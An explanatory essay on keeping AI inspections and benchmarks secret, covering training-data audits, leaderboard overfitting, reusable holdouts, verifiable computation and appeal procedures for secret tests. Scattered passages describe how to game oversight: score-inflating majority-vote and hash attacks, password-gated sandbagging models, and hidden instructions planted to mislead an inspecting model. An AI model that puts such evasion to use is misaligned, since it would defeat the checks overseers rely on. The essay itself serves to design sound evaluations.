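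In *Bugs in our pockets*, 14 security experts (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) ask what would stop a government from adding lawful material it disliked to the list. In their view, only policy decisions would keep the system from expanding beyond abuse images, and a software update would be enough to make it search text, voice or video. They also argue that people with enough knowledge could evade the fingerprints. They found no design that would greatly help law enforcement without seriously endangering the privacy and security of law-abiding people.

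Apple had said that it would refuse requests to add other images and that its reviewers would notice if innocent images were flagged. The rule about separate jurisdictions would also have made secret additions harder. None of these safeguards would have constrained governments that worked together or openly changed the law.

Light Blue Touchpaper's *Bugs in our pockets?* (2021) reports that Apple delayed the launch after widespread pushback. Apple had scrapped the system by September 2023, according to the blog post *A (late) Layman’s Overview of the Technology Behind Apple’s CSAM Detection*.

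The privacy objection is weaker for AI inspections, which would examine a company's dataset rather than ordinary people's private photos. But evasion is a bigger problem, because Apple controlled the software on its phones, whereas an AI developer controls its own computers. If the developer has to calculate the fingerprints, it knows how they work and can reword a suspicious document until its fingerprint changes, even without seeing the list.

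### Audits of private training data

Most published methods for auditing private training data protect the developer's secrets but not the inspector's. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, ZkAudit. The developer commits to its dataset and weights and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that training on the data produced the weights. A user can then send an audit function, such as a search for copyrighted works. The developer runs the function on the committed data and returns the answer with a proof that it did so. The user never sees the data, but the developer can read the function and any list it contains.

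ZkAudit proves that the audited data is the training data, though only for small image classifiers and recommender systems. Proving a training step for a single image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. A complete audit cost as little as $10 for a recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that the alternative, secure multi-party computation with protection against cheating, could require 5 petabytes of traffic and $450,000 in network fees to train an eight-layer network.

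The audit function could be the blinding step of private set intersection. The developer would prove that it had blinded every committed document correctly, and the inspector would privately compare the results with its list. The function would then contain nothing secret, but the developer would have to prove billions of blinding steps in addition to the training itself.

Proofs of training still require a lot of computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes them as substantially harder than proofs of a model's answers, because training takes longer, is far more complex and often involves randomness. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is one attempt at an efficient proof of training for large language models.

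EleutherAI, a language model research group, tried a simpler approach with OpenMined. EleutherAI acted as the developer and hosted more than 200,000 documents, most of them ordinary web text and some from a sensitive biological dataset supplied by the UK's AISI. According to OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, the aim was to test whether an outside evaluator could search the data for dangerous knowledge without being able to read it directly.

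The evaluator wrote a keyword search using mock data and submitted the code. EleutherAI reviewed the code before it ran on the real documents, then inspected the results and released only a summary.

| Search term | Share of returned documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 11% | 60% |
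| "influenza" | 21% | 57% |

A simple search can perform this poorly even when nobody is trying to evade it. The evaluator could calculate these figures only because the relevant documents were already known. EleutherAI advises evaluators to measure a search's accuracy beforehand, since they can't easily do so on hidden data. The developer also saw the search terms, and the project did not verify that a search had used the promised data, leaving that for future work.

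An inspector can instead use a statistical test to look for traces of the documents in the model. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods for testing whether training included a particular document or any part of a collection, and for picking out the most suspicious items. The inspector could then challenge a clean result without relying on data from the developer, but would usually have to run the listed documents through the model, and so would need an enclave or something similar to keep them secret.

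The methods that don't depend on an enclave each leave something unprotected or unproven:

| Method | Hides the list from the developer | Hides other data from the inspector | Proves the data is the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private set intersection alone | Yes | Yes | No |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, for small models |
| EleutherAI and OpenMined | No | Yes | No |
| Liu and Sharma, with open data | Yes | No | Yes, with a small chance of error |

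No deployed system appears to hide an inspector's list while checking the full pretraining data of a large language model. An enclave is probably the most practical way to build one. The developer would send in its data and the inspector an encrypted list. Software inside would check the data against the developer's commitment, then search it for items on the list. Re-execution would confirm that this data had produced the model.

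The inspector could also keep its method of fuzzy matching secret, so the developer couldn't reword documents until they passed. The enclave would have to read about 60 terabytes of text for a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, which is a lot but not impractical. The developer would have to let a program search all of its data despite being able to read only part of the program's code, and both sides would have to trust the hardware.

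## What results reveal and how often a test can be reused

An enclave or a cryptographic protocol can hide every question from the developer, but the inspector still has to report a result that depends on those questions. A developer that submits many models can compare their results and tune its models to the test without seeing the questions.

Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model, all equally good, and an inspector scores each one on the same 1,000 secret questions. Every version has a 50 percent chance of answering any question correctly. The standard deviation of a score is then

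√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. The highest of 27 independent scores lies, on average, about two standard deviations above the mean, so the best version should score about 53 percent. The developer can release that version and advertise its score, having gained 3 points by luck. On 1,000 new questions, the same version would drop back to about 50 percent.

Real versions of a model tend to get the same questions right, so their scores vary less than this and the gain from luck is smaller. The versions may also differ in quality, in which case the best score partly reflects a better model.

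### Meta's 27 private variants

The number 27 comes from a dispute about Chatbot Arena, a website run by the company LMArena. Visitors type a question, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of the votes. Developers can test unreleased models there under false names and get the results privately.

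*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they withdrew, so they could show only the best one. The paper simulates how much this would help but reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

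Their experiment on the real site is better evidence. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference is noise. That is correct, but a developer exploits noise when it picks the best of many scores. LMArena estimates the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which is plausible. With that many votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good models should score about 14 points too high. Fewer votes make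 the gain larger. The identical copies had margins of roughly 21 points either way. If those are 95 percent intervals, the best of 27 such copies would gain about 21 points from luck.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on LMArena's side, adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. LMArena also argues that the effect of luck fades because visitors keep asking new questions. Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena marks the score of a model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The policy still lets developers test several variants, and it doesn't adopt Singh and colleagues' recommendation to require them to publish every result.

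New votes correct a lucky score on Chatbot Arena. An inspector with a fixed set of questions doesn't get this correction, because rerunning the chosen model on the same 1,000 questions would give roughly the same inflated 53 percent.

### When each attempt builds on earlier scores

In the example with 27 versions, the developer uses the scores only to pick a winner. The gain grows slowly with the number of versions k, roughly in proportion to √(log k / n), where n is the number of questions. A developer that uses earlier scores to construct its next submission can gain much more. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how an entrant in a machine-learning competition could do this with yes-or-no questions:

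1. Submit k sets of random answers and look at their scores.
2. Keep the sets that score above 50 percent.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

A random set that scores 52 percent agrees with the answer key slightly more often than chance, so it contains a weak hint about every question. The majority vote adds up the hints. The gain grows in proportion to √(k/n), with no logarithm to slow it down. For a test of 1,000 questions, the expected scores are:

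| Number of attempts | Best single attempt | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 53% | 54% |
| 100 | 54% | 57% |
| 400 | 55% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% |

On new questions, all of these submissions would score 50 percent.

This attack would work even if the inspector ran the test in an enclave. The developer could submit a program that hashes the text of each question together with the attempt number, and answers yes if the hash is even. The answers would be random but repeatable, so the final program could reproduce those from the attempts that scored well and take a majority vote. An inspector who read the program would notice the trick. But a team that keeps only the changes that raise its score is doing something similar, perhaps without realising it.

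### The reusable holdout

An inspector can safely answer many more submissions by releasing less about each one. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues described one way to do this, the reusable holdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The inspector needs a public set of questions and a secret set from the same source, and chooses a tolerance and a budget.

For each model, the algorithm calculates the score on both sets. If the two scores differ by less than the tolerance, it releases the public score, which the developer could have worked out for itself. If they differ by more, it releases the secret score with random noise added and takes one unit from the budget. When the budget runs out, the inspector has to stop or write a new secret set.

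Suppose the tolerance is 4 points. If a model scores 62 percent on the public questions and 60 on the secret ones, the algorithm reports 62. A model that has memorised the public questions might score 75 and 60, and the algorithm would then report a number near 60, such as 60.7. The algorithm also adds noise to the comparison, so the developer can't find the exact point at which it switches from the public score to the secret one.

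The guarantee holds however the developer chooses its submissions. With high probability, every answer is within a chosen error of the model's true score until the budget runs out. The noise makes this possible by limiting how much any single secret question affects the answers. The number of secret questions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions and roughly with the square root of the budget.

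In return, the inspector gives less precise answers and needs a much larger secret set than it would for a single test. The public and secret questions also have to be equally hard, or honest models could use up the budget. In ARC-AGI-1, for example, they are not equally hard.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own algorithm, the Ladder, doesn't need a public set. It uses a step size η and stores the best score it has released to the developer. If a new model beats that score by more than η, the algorithm rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of η, releases it, and stores it as the new best. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a step of 2 points and a best score of 60, a model that scores 61.5 gets the answer 60, and one that scores 63.5 gets 64.

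The developer learns little because most attempts get the same answer as the one before. A score can rise by 2 points at most about 50 times, so a full history of the answers only has to list which attempts improved and their new scores. Blum and Hardt's proof gives a bound under which the answers to 1,000 attempts fit into about 900 bits, compared with about 10,000 bits for 1,000 full scores on a test of 1,000 questions.

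With a suitable step size, the error in the best score is at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

compared with √(k/n) for a leaderboard that releases every score. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than √(log k / n). The cube root is expensive, because halving the error takes about eight times as many questions, while four times as many would be enough in an ordinary sample. By their formula, an inspector who wanted to be 95 percent sure of an error below 6 points after 1,000 attempts would need at least about 200,000 questions. Secret tests are usually far smaller than that. FrontierMath, for instance, has 338 problems.

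The Ladder did much better in experiments than the guarantee requires. Blum and Hardt tried a version that sets its own step size, releasing a new score only if the improvement is larger than its estimated standard error. When they ran their majority-vote attack with 4,000 hidden answers, the ordinary scoring method of Kaggle, a competition website, gave a strongly inflated result, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would explain.

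Recalculating the rankings of a real Kaggle competition with the Ladder, using 1,785 usable entries from 200 teams, changed a few places in the top ten, by amounts too small to be statistically significant. However, the teams had barely overfitted to the test, so the result shows that the Ladder would have done little harm there but gives no evidence that the competition needed it.

A developer can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts, since each account gets its own answers. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. AI companies could use subsidiaries or business partners in the same way, so the inspector would have to treat them all as one developer.

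### What a worker learns from a rejection

Even revealing only "accept" or "reject" can undermine a check. Cryptographers encountered this problem in verifiable computation, where a client gives a large calculation to a more powerful computer and wants proof that the answer is right. *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Gennaro, Gentry and Parno, 2009) presented a scheme in which the client prepares once, doing about as much work as the calculation itself, and can then use a secret key to check many answers with little computation.

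Chung, Kalai and Vadhan (2010) point out in *Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that this works only as long as the worker doesn't learn that the client has rejected a proof. The client must either keep a rejection secret or repeat the computationally heavy preparation.

A simpler scheme, which Chung and colleagues use as a first step towards their own, helps to explain why. The client works out the answer to one input in advance. It then sends the worker that input and the one it wants answered, in random order. If the worker gets the known answer right, the client accepts the other one. A worker that falsifies one of the two answers escapes detection half the time. But if that worker learns the verdict, it also learns which input was the check. The client can't use that check again, because the worker would answer it correctly and falsify everything else.

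A worker that sees enough verdicts can eventually get the client to accept a false answer, which Parno, Raykova and Vaikuntanathan call the "rejection problem" in *How to Delegate and Verify in Public*. This doesn't necessarily mean the worker learns the secret key, but the client loses its protection either way.

An AI inspector who reuses control questions has the same problem. Suppose 20 of 400 answers are to control questions, and the inspector reports every mismatch. A developer that altered a different answer in each inspection would know all 20 control questions after 400 inspections, or sooner if it altered several at a time. Penalties would normally deter this, unless the developer could pass off each mismatch as a hardware fault.

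Later schemes removed the problem in different ways. Chung and colleagues reduced the client's preparation so much that the client can repeat it after a rejection instead of hiding the verdict. They also designed a version that avoids the delay if errors are rare. Parno and colleagues eliminated the long-term secret. In their scheme, checking an answer depends only on a public key and random numbers that the client picks for that calculation, so the verdict on one answer doesn't help in faking the next.

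*Efficiently Verifiable Computation on Encrypted Data* (Fiore, Gennaro and Pastro, 2014) defines security to hold even if the worker learns the verdicts, and presents schemes that meet this definition. A related tool, the garbled circuit, is a scrambled program that hides both the calculation and its input. Earlier garbled circuits were safe for only one input. *Reusable Garbled Circuits and Succinct Functional Encryption* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Popa) presents the first that the same user can safely run on many inputs.

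An inspector can copy the first two solutions without advanced cryptography by replacing control questions after each reported mismatch or by drawing new ones for every inspection. Both cost money because someone has to establish the true answers to the new questions.

### Coarse verdicts, delays and limits

A pass or fail usually reveals less than a score, but this depends on the pass mark. The majority-vote attack uses only whether each attempt scored above 50 percent, so with a pass mark of 50 it would work as well from verdicts as from full scores. With a pass mark of 70, random answers would always fail and reveal nothing. A developer whose model already scored close to 70 could still learn from the verdicts by making small random changes to the model.

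Coarse verdicts also leave the public unable to tell which of two models that passed is safer, or whether a model is getting closer to the limit with each release.

Delaying the result prevents a developer from using it to adjust the same model. Kaggle does this by calculating its final ranking after a competition closes, on a part of the test that has not affected any published score. An AI inspector could wait until the developer has committed to the version it intends to release. But a developer that then fails has to change a finished model, which may delay the release by weeks. The time for testing before release is already tight, according to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* by AISI, the UK institute that took part in the 2024 enclave trial. AISI estimated that a round of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and that its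 most thorough tests can take several weeks.

A limit on attempts reduces the gain from luck. In the opening example, a developer limited to three versions would gain 1.3 points on average, compared with 3 points for 27 versions. Singh and colleagues suggest a limit of three variants at a time on Chatbot Arena. An inspector that records every attempt can also set a stricter pass mark for a developer that has made many. These restrictions can hurt honest developers, which may fail a borderline test by bad luck, or repair a real fault and find they have no attempts left.

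### New questions and reserve sets

The inspector can keep changing the questions instead of restricting what it releases. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues describe benchmarks that generate questions from templates, so that every model gets a new set. A template for a hacking test might vary the network layout, the location of the fault and the file names.

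Fresh questions make it harder to compare models. If two equally good models each answer a different set of 1,000 questions and get about half of them right, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 2.2 points. A gap of up to about 4 points could easily be due to chance. When both models answer the same questions, some of this noise cancels out because a hard question is usually hard for both.

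Developers can also learn what kind of question to expect. Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena and tested them on ArenaHard, a separate test that resembles it. The model trained without Arena data won 23.5 percent of its comparisons, while the one trained on a mix with 70 percent Arena data won 49.9 percent. The Arena data had limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena answers that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the live site. The result still suggests that an inspector needs to vary the question templates as well as the details filled into them.

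A reserve set helps the inspector tell whether a test is still valid. The inspector writes more questions than it needs and withholds some from every model. If a model later scores much better on the regular questions than on the reserve, its developer has probably fitted it to the regular questions, either directly or by using its scores as feedback.

A small reserve gives only an imprecise estimate of the gap between scores on the regular and reserve questions. With 1,000 regular questions, 200 reserve questions and scores near 50 percent, the gap has a standard deviation of 3.9 points, so the inspector could only be confident about a gap of around 8 points or more. A reserve of 1,000 questions would lower that threshold to about 4 points but double the cost of writing the test. Each use of the reserve also exposes it a little, particularly if the inspector tells the developer what it found.

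AISI uses a similar separation to keep its own staff from overfitting. Its evaluators look for the instructions and tools that bring out a model's full ability, and they do this on different tasks from the ones they use for scoring. If they used the same tasks for both, they would overestimate the model.

### Rotation, redrawn thresholds and retirement

An inspector with 5,000 questions could divide them into five sets and use one set in each inspection. If someone steals or logs one set, the other four remain unseen. Rotation gives no extra protection against the majority-vote attack, though, because each set would receive a fifth of the attempts but would also have a fifth of the questions. The ratio k/n, and therefore the gain, would be the same as if the inspector had used all 5,000 every time. Using all the questions each time would also give more precise scores and make models easier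 to compare. Rotation is therefore better when the developer's servers can read the questions, and one large set is better inside a sound enclave.

Redrawing a secret threshold for each inspection costs almost nothing, but two identical models can then get different verdicts. A developer can also raise its chance of passing by trying repeatedly. With a one-in-four chance on each attempt, as in the earlier example, it would have a 76 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts if the threshold were redrawn each time. An inspector who redraws thresholds therefore needs to limit the number of attempts.

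Scoring weights can change in a similar way. In an economic model that Truong and colleagues cite, the examiner announces two possible sets of weights and picks one at random. This can work better than publishing the exact weights if the person being examined dislikes risk and knows their own strengths better than the examiner does, because without knowing which set applies, they have to work on everything that might count.

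Eventually the inspector has to retire a test. It can then publish the questions so that outsiders can check them for mistakes and developers can practice on them. But the inspector has to pay for a new test, and the new scores can't be compared with the old ones unless it runs both tests on the same models for a while to see how the results correspond. Keeping an old test in use can be worse. In another example that Truong and colleagues cite, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming problems from the website Codeforces and none of ten recent ones.

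NIST, the US standards institute, avoids publishing its test data. It often keeps the pictures from its face recognition tests secret even after an evaluation ends. This lets it reuse the pictures, but outsiders can't check them.

Truong and colleagues recommend that test makers keep a benchmark's content private but publish its design, which includes a definition of the ability the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. Their model is the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Its questions are confidential, but the College Board publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict university grades. A public design makes it easier to replace questions, because outsiders can judge whether the new ones should measure the same ability. It also gives a private test maker less opportunity to shape a benchmark in favour of paying clients.

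Truong and colleagues' recommendation is unclear about whether the scoring rule should be secret. They treat the rules for marking answers and combining them into a score as private, but they also list scoring criteria among the things that should be public. An inspector could publish the general criteria, such as what counts as a harmful answer, and keep the exact weights and pass mark secret.

### Telling the developer what to fix

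All these measures make results less informative, which makes it harder for a developer to repair its model. A developer told only that its model failed doesn't know what to change. But if the inspector reveals which questions the model failed, the developer can train the model to handle those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

This conflict hardly arises for secrets that the inspector uses only once. If the inspector reruns a segment of training and the result doesn't match the developer's record, it can say exactly where and by how much they differ, because the next inspection will use a different random selection. The inspector can also identify a banned document it found in the training data without revealing the rest of its list. Test questions are harder to disclose because the inspector usually wants to use them again.

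AISI describes feedback to developers as one of the main purposes of outside testing. For example, it might tell a developer which specific attacks get past its safeguards, or in which areas of risk the model complies with openly harmful requests. The second reveals less about the tests, since it names a subject but not the questions. AISI wrote this before February 2025, when it changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. At the time, it thought the science was too young for its tests to certify a model as safe, so it had less reason to keep its findings from developers than an inspector issuing verdicts would.

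An inspector that issues verdicts can show the developer some failures and retest on questions it has held back. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 40 of 200 secret test conversations. The inspector describes the pattern, for example that the model refuses direct requests but complies when the user presents them as part of a story. It gives the developer ten of the failed conversations as examples and stops using them in tests. After the developer repairs the model, the inspector tests it on 50 new conversations of the same kind and passes it if it fails no more than two.

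| What the developer did | Failure rate on new conversations | Chance of passing the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed only the ten examples | 20% | 0.1% |
| Made a partial repair | 10% | 11% |
| Repaired the fault | 1% | 99% |

The new conversations have to differ from the examples in more than wording, or the developer could pass by training the model on paraphrases. They also have to include some harmless requests for ordinary stories, because otherwise a model that refused to write any fiction would pass the retest despite being less useful.

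Each round of this procedure uses up ten examples, plus the 50 new conversations if the developer's servers can read them. In that case, a reserve of 600 would last ten rounds. If the test ran inside an enclave, the inspector could reuse the 50 conversations but would still need to limit retests, because the developer would learn a little from every verdict.

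## How a developer can contest a test it cannot see

A developer that fails a secret test may suspect the test was at fault, but it can't look at the questions to find out. The answer key could contain mistakes. The inspector could have changed the pass mark after seeing the score, chosen questions that suit a rival's model, or used the test to spy. Harack and colleagues give the example of a test that checks whether the developer's training code uses a particular algorithm. Each such test reveals one fact about the code, so a series of them could reveal much of it.

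A wrong test result can harm an honest developer. In one arrangement that Harack and colleagues describe, hardware encrypts a newly trained model with a key from each side, so the developer can't use the model until the inspector finishes its checks and hands over its key. The inspector can withhold the key if the results are inconsistent. This puts pressure on a developer that has broken the rules, but an honest developer that fails a faulty test also can't use its model until someone finds the fault.

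Developers currently have more power than evaluators in these disputes. Bucknall and colleagues point out that outside evaluations are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the terms can walk away. They warn that a badly written legal requirement could reverse the imbalance and put the security of models at risk.

The public has a different complaint, which is that outsiders can't tell whether a secret test was too easy or whether it measured what the inspector claims. A pass therefore reassures only people who already trust the inspector.

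### Two arguments for openness

Bucknall and colleagues want more privacy for evaluators. One of the two counterarguments they consider is that the public should be able to see how evaluators work, because scrutiny keeps the quality of evaluations high. They find this compelling, but answer that openness is a matter of degree. An accreditation body could approve evaluators that meet a standard, or the amount of secrecy could depend on the subject, with tests that touch on national security staying private and others becoming more open.

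Accreditation applies to an organisation as a whole, and a competent organisation can still write a faulty question. If tests on more sensitive subjects were kept more secret, tests of weapons knowledge and hacking skill would get the least scrutiny, even though a wrong verdict on them could do the most damage. So those tests need reviewers who can read them in private.

The other argument is that developers know their models best and could help evaluators find more. Bucknall and colleagues cite an audit of one of Anthropic's models by ARC, the organisation now called METR. After reading the final report, Anthropic concluded that it "could have helped ARC be more successful in identifying concerning behavior" if it had known more about the approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get many of the same benefits from deeper access to the model and more information about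 it. Evaluators might have to rediscover things the developer already knows, but the researchers think independence may justify the repeated work.

The reply is only partly convincing, because a developer can't volunteer the right advice if it doesn't know what the evaluator is attempting. But Anthropic's remark was about the approach, and an inspector can explain its approach without showing the questions. It could let the developer's engineers help with practice tasks, then score the model on tasks they haven't seen. The inspector shouldn't depend on this help, because under a cap on hacking skill, a developer makes its model more likely to fail by helping the inspector bring out more of the model's ability.

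### When reading the program reveals the method

The conflict is sharpest in proposals for treaties. The scheme in Harack and colleagues' Oxford report relies on both sides inspecting the hardware and code that carry out the checks. A state is unlikely to let a rival's program read its most sensitive models unless its own engineers can confirm that the program won't copy them. The report recommends that rival states build the hardware and code together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear verification, or develop them in public and pay anyone who finds a serious flaw.

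However, a developer that reads a program for detecting cheating also learns what kinds of cheating it can find. Harack and colleagues describe a developer that trains a model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, so that the model seems harmless in a test of dangerous skills. An inspector might use a program to search the training data for the password by looking for unusual strings that often come before correct answers. A developer that read this program could choose a password made of ordinary words.

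In Harack and colleagues' scheme, the developer can read a test's code and refuse to run it, but the inspector may be unable to show that the code is reasonable without revealing all of it. They expect the two sides to go back and forth proposing different ways of checking, and say it is unclear where this would end. Refusing is also risky for the developer, because other states may take the refusal of a reasonable test as a sign of guilt.

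Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, suggests that all parties could inspect the code "down to the byte" while the inspector keeps the content of its tests secret. This works best if the inspector puts as much of the detection method as it can into data rather than code. With a simple probe, for example, both sides can read the program, and only the list of numbers it uses needs to stay secret. If some of the code must also stay hidden, an allowlist can restrict it to harmless functions.

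| Part of the inspection | Who can read it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and operating system | Both sides, and preferably the public | Outsiders can find faults, and the design reveals little about the test |
| Program that runs the test | Both sides, except for passages that reveal the method | The developer needs to know that the program can't copy its model |
| Output format | Both sides | It limits what the inspector can learn |
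| Questions, answer key and numbers in a probe | The inspector and neutral reviewers | The developer could prepare for them |
| Selection of records | Both sides, after the developer has committed to its records | The developer could fake the records that the inspector won't check |
| Private keys | Only the owner of each key | A copy would let someone else read secrets or forge signatures |

In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) proposes a system in which everyone can read the whole program. A language model inside an enclave reads the developer's files and answers the inspector's questions about them. The program is the same for every inspection, so only the questions reveal what the inspector is looking for. Each answer is true, false, unsure or error. A choice among four answers carries 2 bits of information, so a session of 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits, which is too few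 to copy a 256-bit key or a model.

Rowstron tested the system on the published code for 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. For example, it checked whether the code implemented the system that the paper described. In the prototype, the language model ran on an outside company's servers, so that company could see some of the files.

The system also gives the developer evidence for a dispute by recording the model's reasoning. It encrypts the record so that only the developer can open it, for example to show a court how the model reached its answer. The record contains every question, so the design protects the developer's files but not the inspector's test. An inspector with secret questions could have the system encrypt the record for a neutral reviewer instead. The developer's computer would still receive the model's file requests, which might reveal a question's subject.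 If the developer hides instructions in its files to mislead the model, Rowstron's system records the attempt but can't reliably prevent it.

### Reviewing a test in private

Moving the method into the data makes the code easier to share, but the developer then has to worry about the data, which could include a question designed to reveal a military secret, as in the camouflage example. Harack and colleagues suggest several ways to look for such questions. Assessors from neutral states could read the test. Reviewers could replace parts of it with openly developed material of the same kind and see whether the results change sharply. The inspector could also declare the test's purpose and commit to its contents before learning which checks the reviewers will run. Each check can surprise the inspector only once, because the inspector can prepare the next test to pass it.

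Harack and colleagues don't claim that these methods solve the problem. Replacing parts of the test would probably not reveal one planted question among 200, since a single question hardly affects the total score. For the same reason, the total score doesn't show the inspector how the model answered any particular question. The developer is therefore safer if the inspector receives only that score than if it receives the model's answers, as AVERI did in the 2026 pilot.

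Human reviewers can make judgments that automated checks can't, but nobody can erase their memories after an inspection. Harack and colleagues therefore propose that assessors work in a neutral data centre that both sides monitor. The developer would have to approve what the assessors see, and the assessors could send out only one bit per judgment, perhaps by raising a flag visible from outside the building. Afterwards they might face a multi-year ban on working for any state or major AI company. In extreme cases they might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

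Microsoft and Huawei set milder precedents by letting governments examine sensitive source code in tightly controlled rooms. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest a neutral intermediary that sees the whole evaluation and tells each side only what it needs to know. This would take no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary to be unbiased.

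### A disputed failure

Suppose an inspector has 200 secret hacking tasks, and a model fails if it solves more than 20 percent of them, a limit that is also secret. The model solves 46 tasks, or 23 percent, and its developer believes some of the tasks are faulty. Five safeguards could help settle the dispute if the two sides agreed on them before the test.

The first is a commitment to the tasks, the scoring program and the limit, which the inspector makes before the run. The inspector adds random characters to each before hashing it, so that the developer can't work out the limit by guessing. After the failure, the inspector reveals the limit and its random characters, and the developer confirms that the limit was 20 percent all along. The inspector can then choose a new limit for its next inspection.

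A neutral body also reviews the test before the run. It confirms that the tasks measure hacking skill, looks for questions aimed at trade secrets, and tries 30 of the 200 tasks, chosen at random. It finds no faults, but this is weak evidence, because if ten of the tasks were faulty, a sample of 30 would miss all of them about 19 percent of the time.

The third safeguard is an agreed form of output. In this case, the enclave releases only the verdict and the number of tasks solved. The number helps the developer decide whether to appeal, because the verdict alone wouldn't show how far the model was over the limit. The model was six tasks over, so one or two faulty tasks wouldn't have changed the verdict.

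The developer appeals, and an outside expert examines the tasks. The developer nominates the expert, and the inspector and the neutral body clear them. In a sealed room, the expert reads the 46 solved tasks and the model's attempts, and reports only whether each task is sound. In seven tasks, the password was in a file that the model could open, so solving them took no hacking skill. The neutral body agrees that all seven are faulty. The verdict now depends on how it counts them:

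| Treatment of the seven faulty tasks | Tasks solved | Share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the score unchanged | 46 of 200 | 23.0% | Fail |
| Count them as unsolved | 39 of 200 | 19.5% | Pass |
| Remove them from the test | 39 of 193 | 20.2% | Fail |

Removing the faulty tasks is the most sensible rule, because a faulty task doesn't measure the model's skill. But the inspector has to include the rule in its original commitment, or either side could argue for whichever rule gives the verdict it wants. The expert should also check the unsolved tasks. Otherwise, the expert would find only the faults that hurt the developer. If eight of the unsolved tasks were impossible, removing those too would raise the share to 21.1 percent.

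If the expert finds no faults in the unsolved tasks, the model still fails, but only by one task. With 193 tasks, the score has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, so the neutral body could reasonably order a new test with fresh tasks.

As a last safeguard, the inspector retires the tasks two years later and publishes them with the random characters, so anyone can check them against the commitment. Outside researchers find four more faulty tasks among the 39 that the model solved. The corrected score is 35 of 189, or 18.5 percent, so the model should have passed.

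This comes too late to help with the model's release, but the inspector can correct its records and may owe the developer compensation. The public also learns how often the expert and the neutral body overlook faults. The inspector may never be able to publish some tests, such as questions about making biological weapons, but a new panel of cleared reviewers could re-examine them.

### Scoring grants with a hidden rubric

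Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes a way to produce some of the evidence for such an appeal automatically. A public agency uses a language model to help score applications for research grants. It hides the model and the rubric (the scoring criteria), because applicants who knew them could write for the model instead of improving their research. The design would work as follows:

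1. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs and publishes a list of hashes for the model, the rubric, the instructions to the model and the software.
2. An applicant submits a proposal. Software hashes the original file, removes any hidden text that might contain instructions to the model, and notes anything suspicious.
3. The model scores the cleaned text inside an enclave. The enclave signs a record that links the original file, the cleaned text, the model, the rubric, the time and the result.
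4. A human panel reads the model's assessment, makes the final decision and logs any disagreement with the scores.
5. If the applicant appeals, an independent auditor checks the record against the published list.

The auditor can establish that the agency used the rubric it committed to, that the model received the right proposal, and that nobody changed the score afterwards. An AI inspector could keep the same kind of record, with the developer in the applicant's place. In the hacking dispute, the record would show whether the inspector changed the limit or replaced a task, but not that seven of the tasks were faulty.

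Bicakci acknowledges that the record doesn't show whether a rubric is fair, since an agency could apply a biased rubric consistently and pass every check. He would prefer an independent body to keep the list of approved hashes, because an agency that keeps its own list has a conflict of interest.

The design's reports could reveal more than an inspector would want. The model scores each part of the rubric separately and gives written reasons. If the score reports that applicants receive include these details, they show much of what the rubric rewards. The paper doesn't report a working system, so nobody knows how well the design's records would hold up in a real appeal.

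### The EU's rules

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the models through an API or by other means, including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

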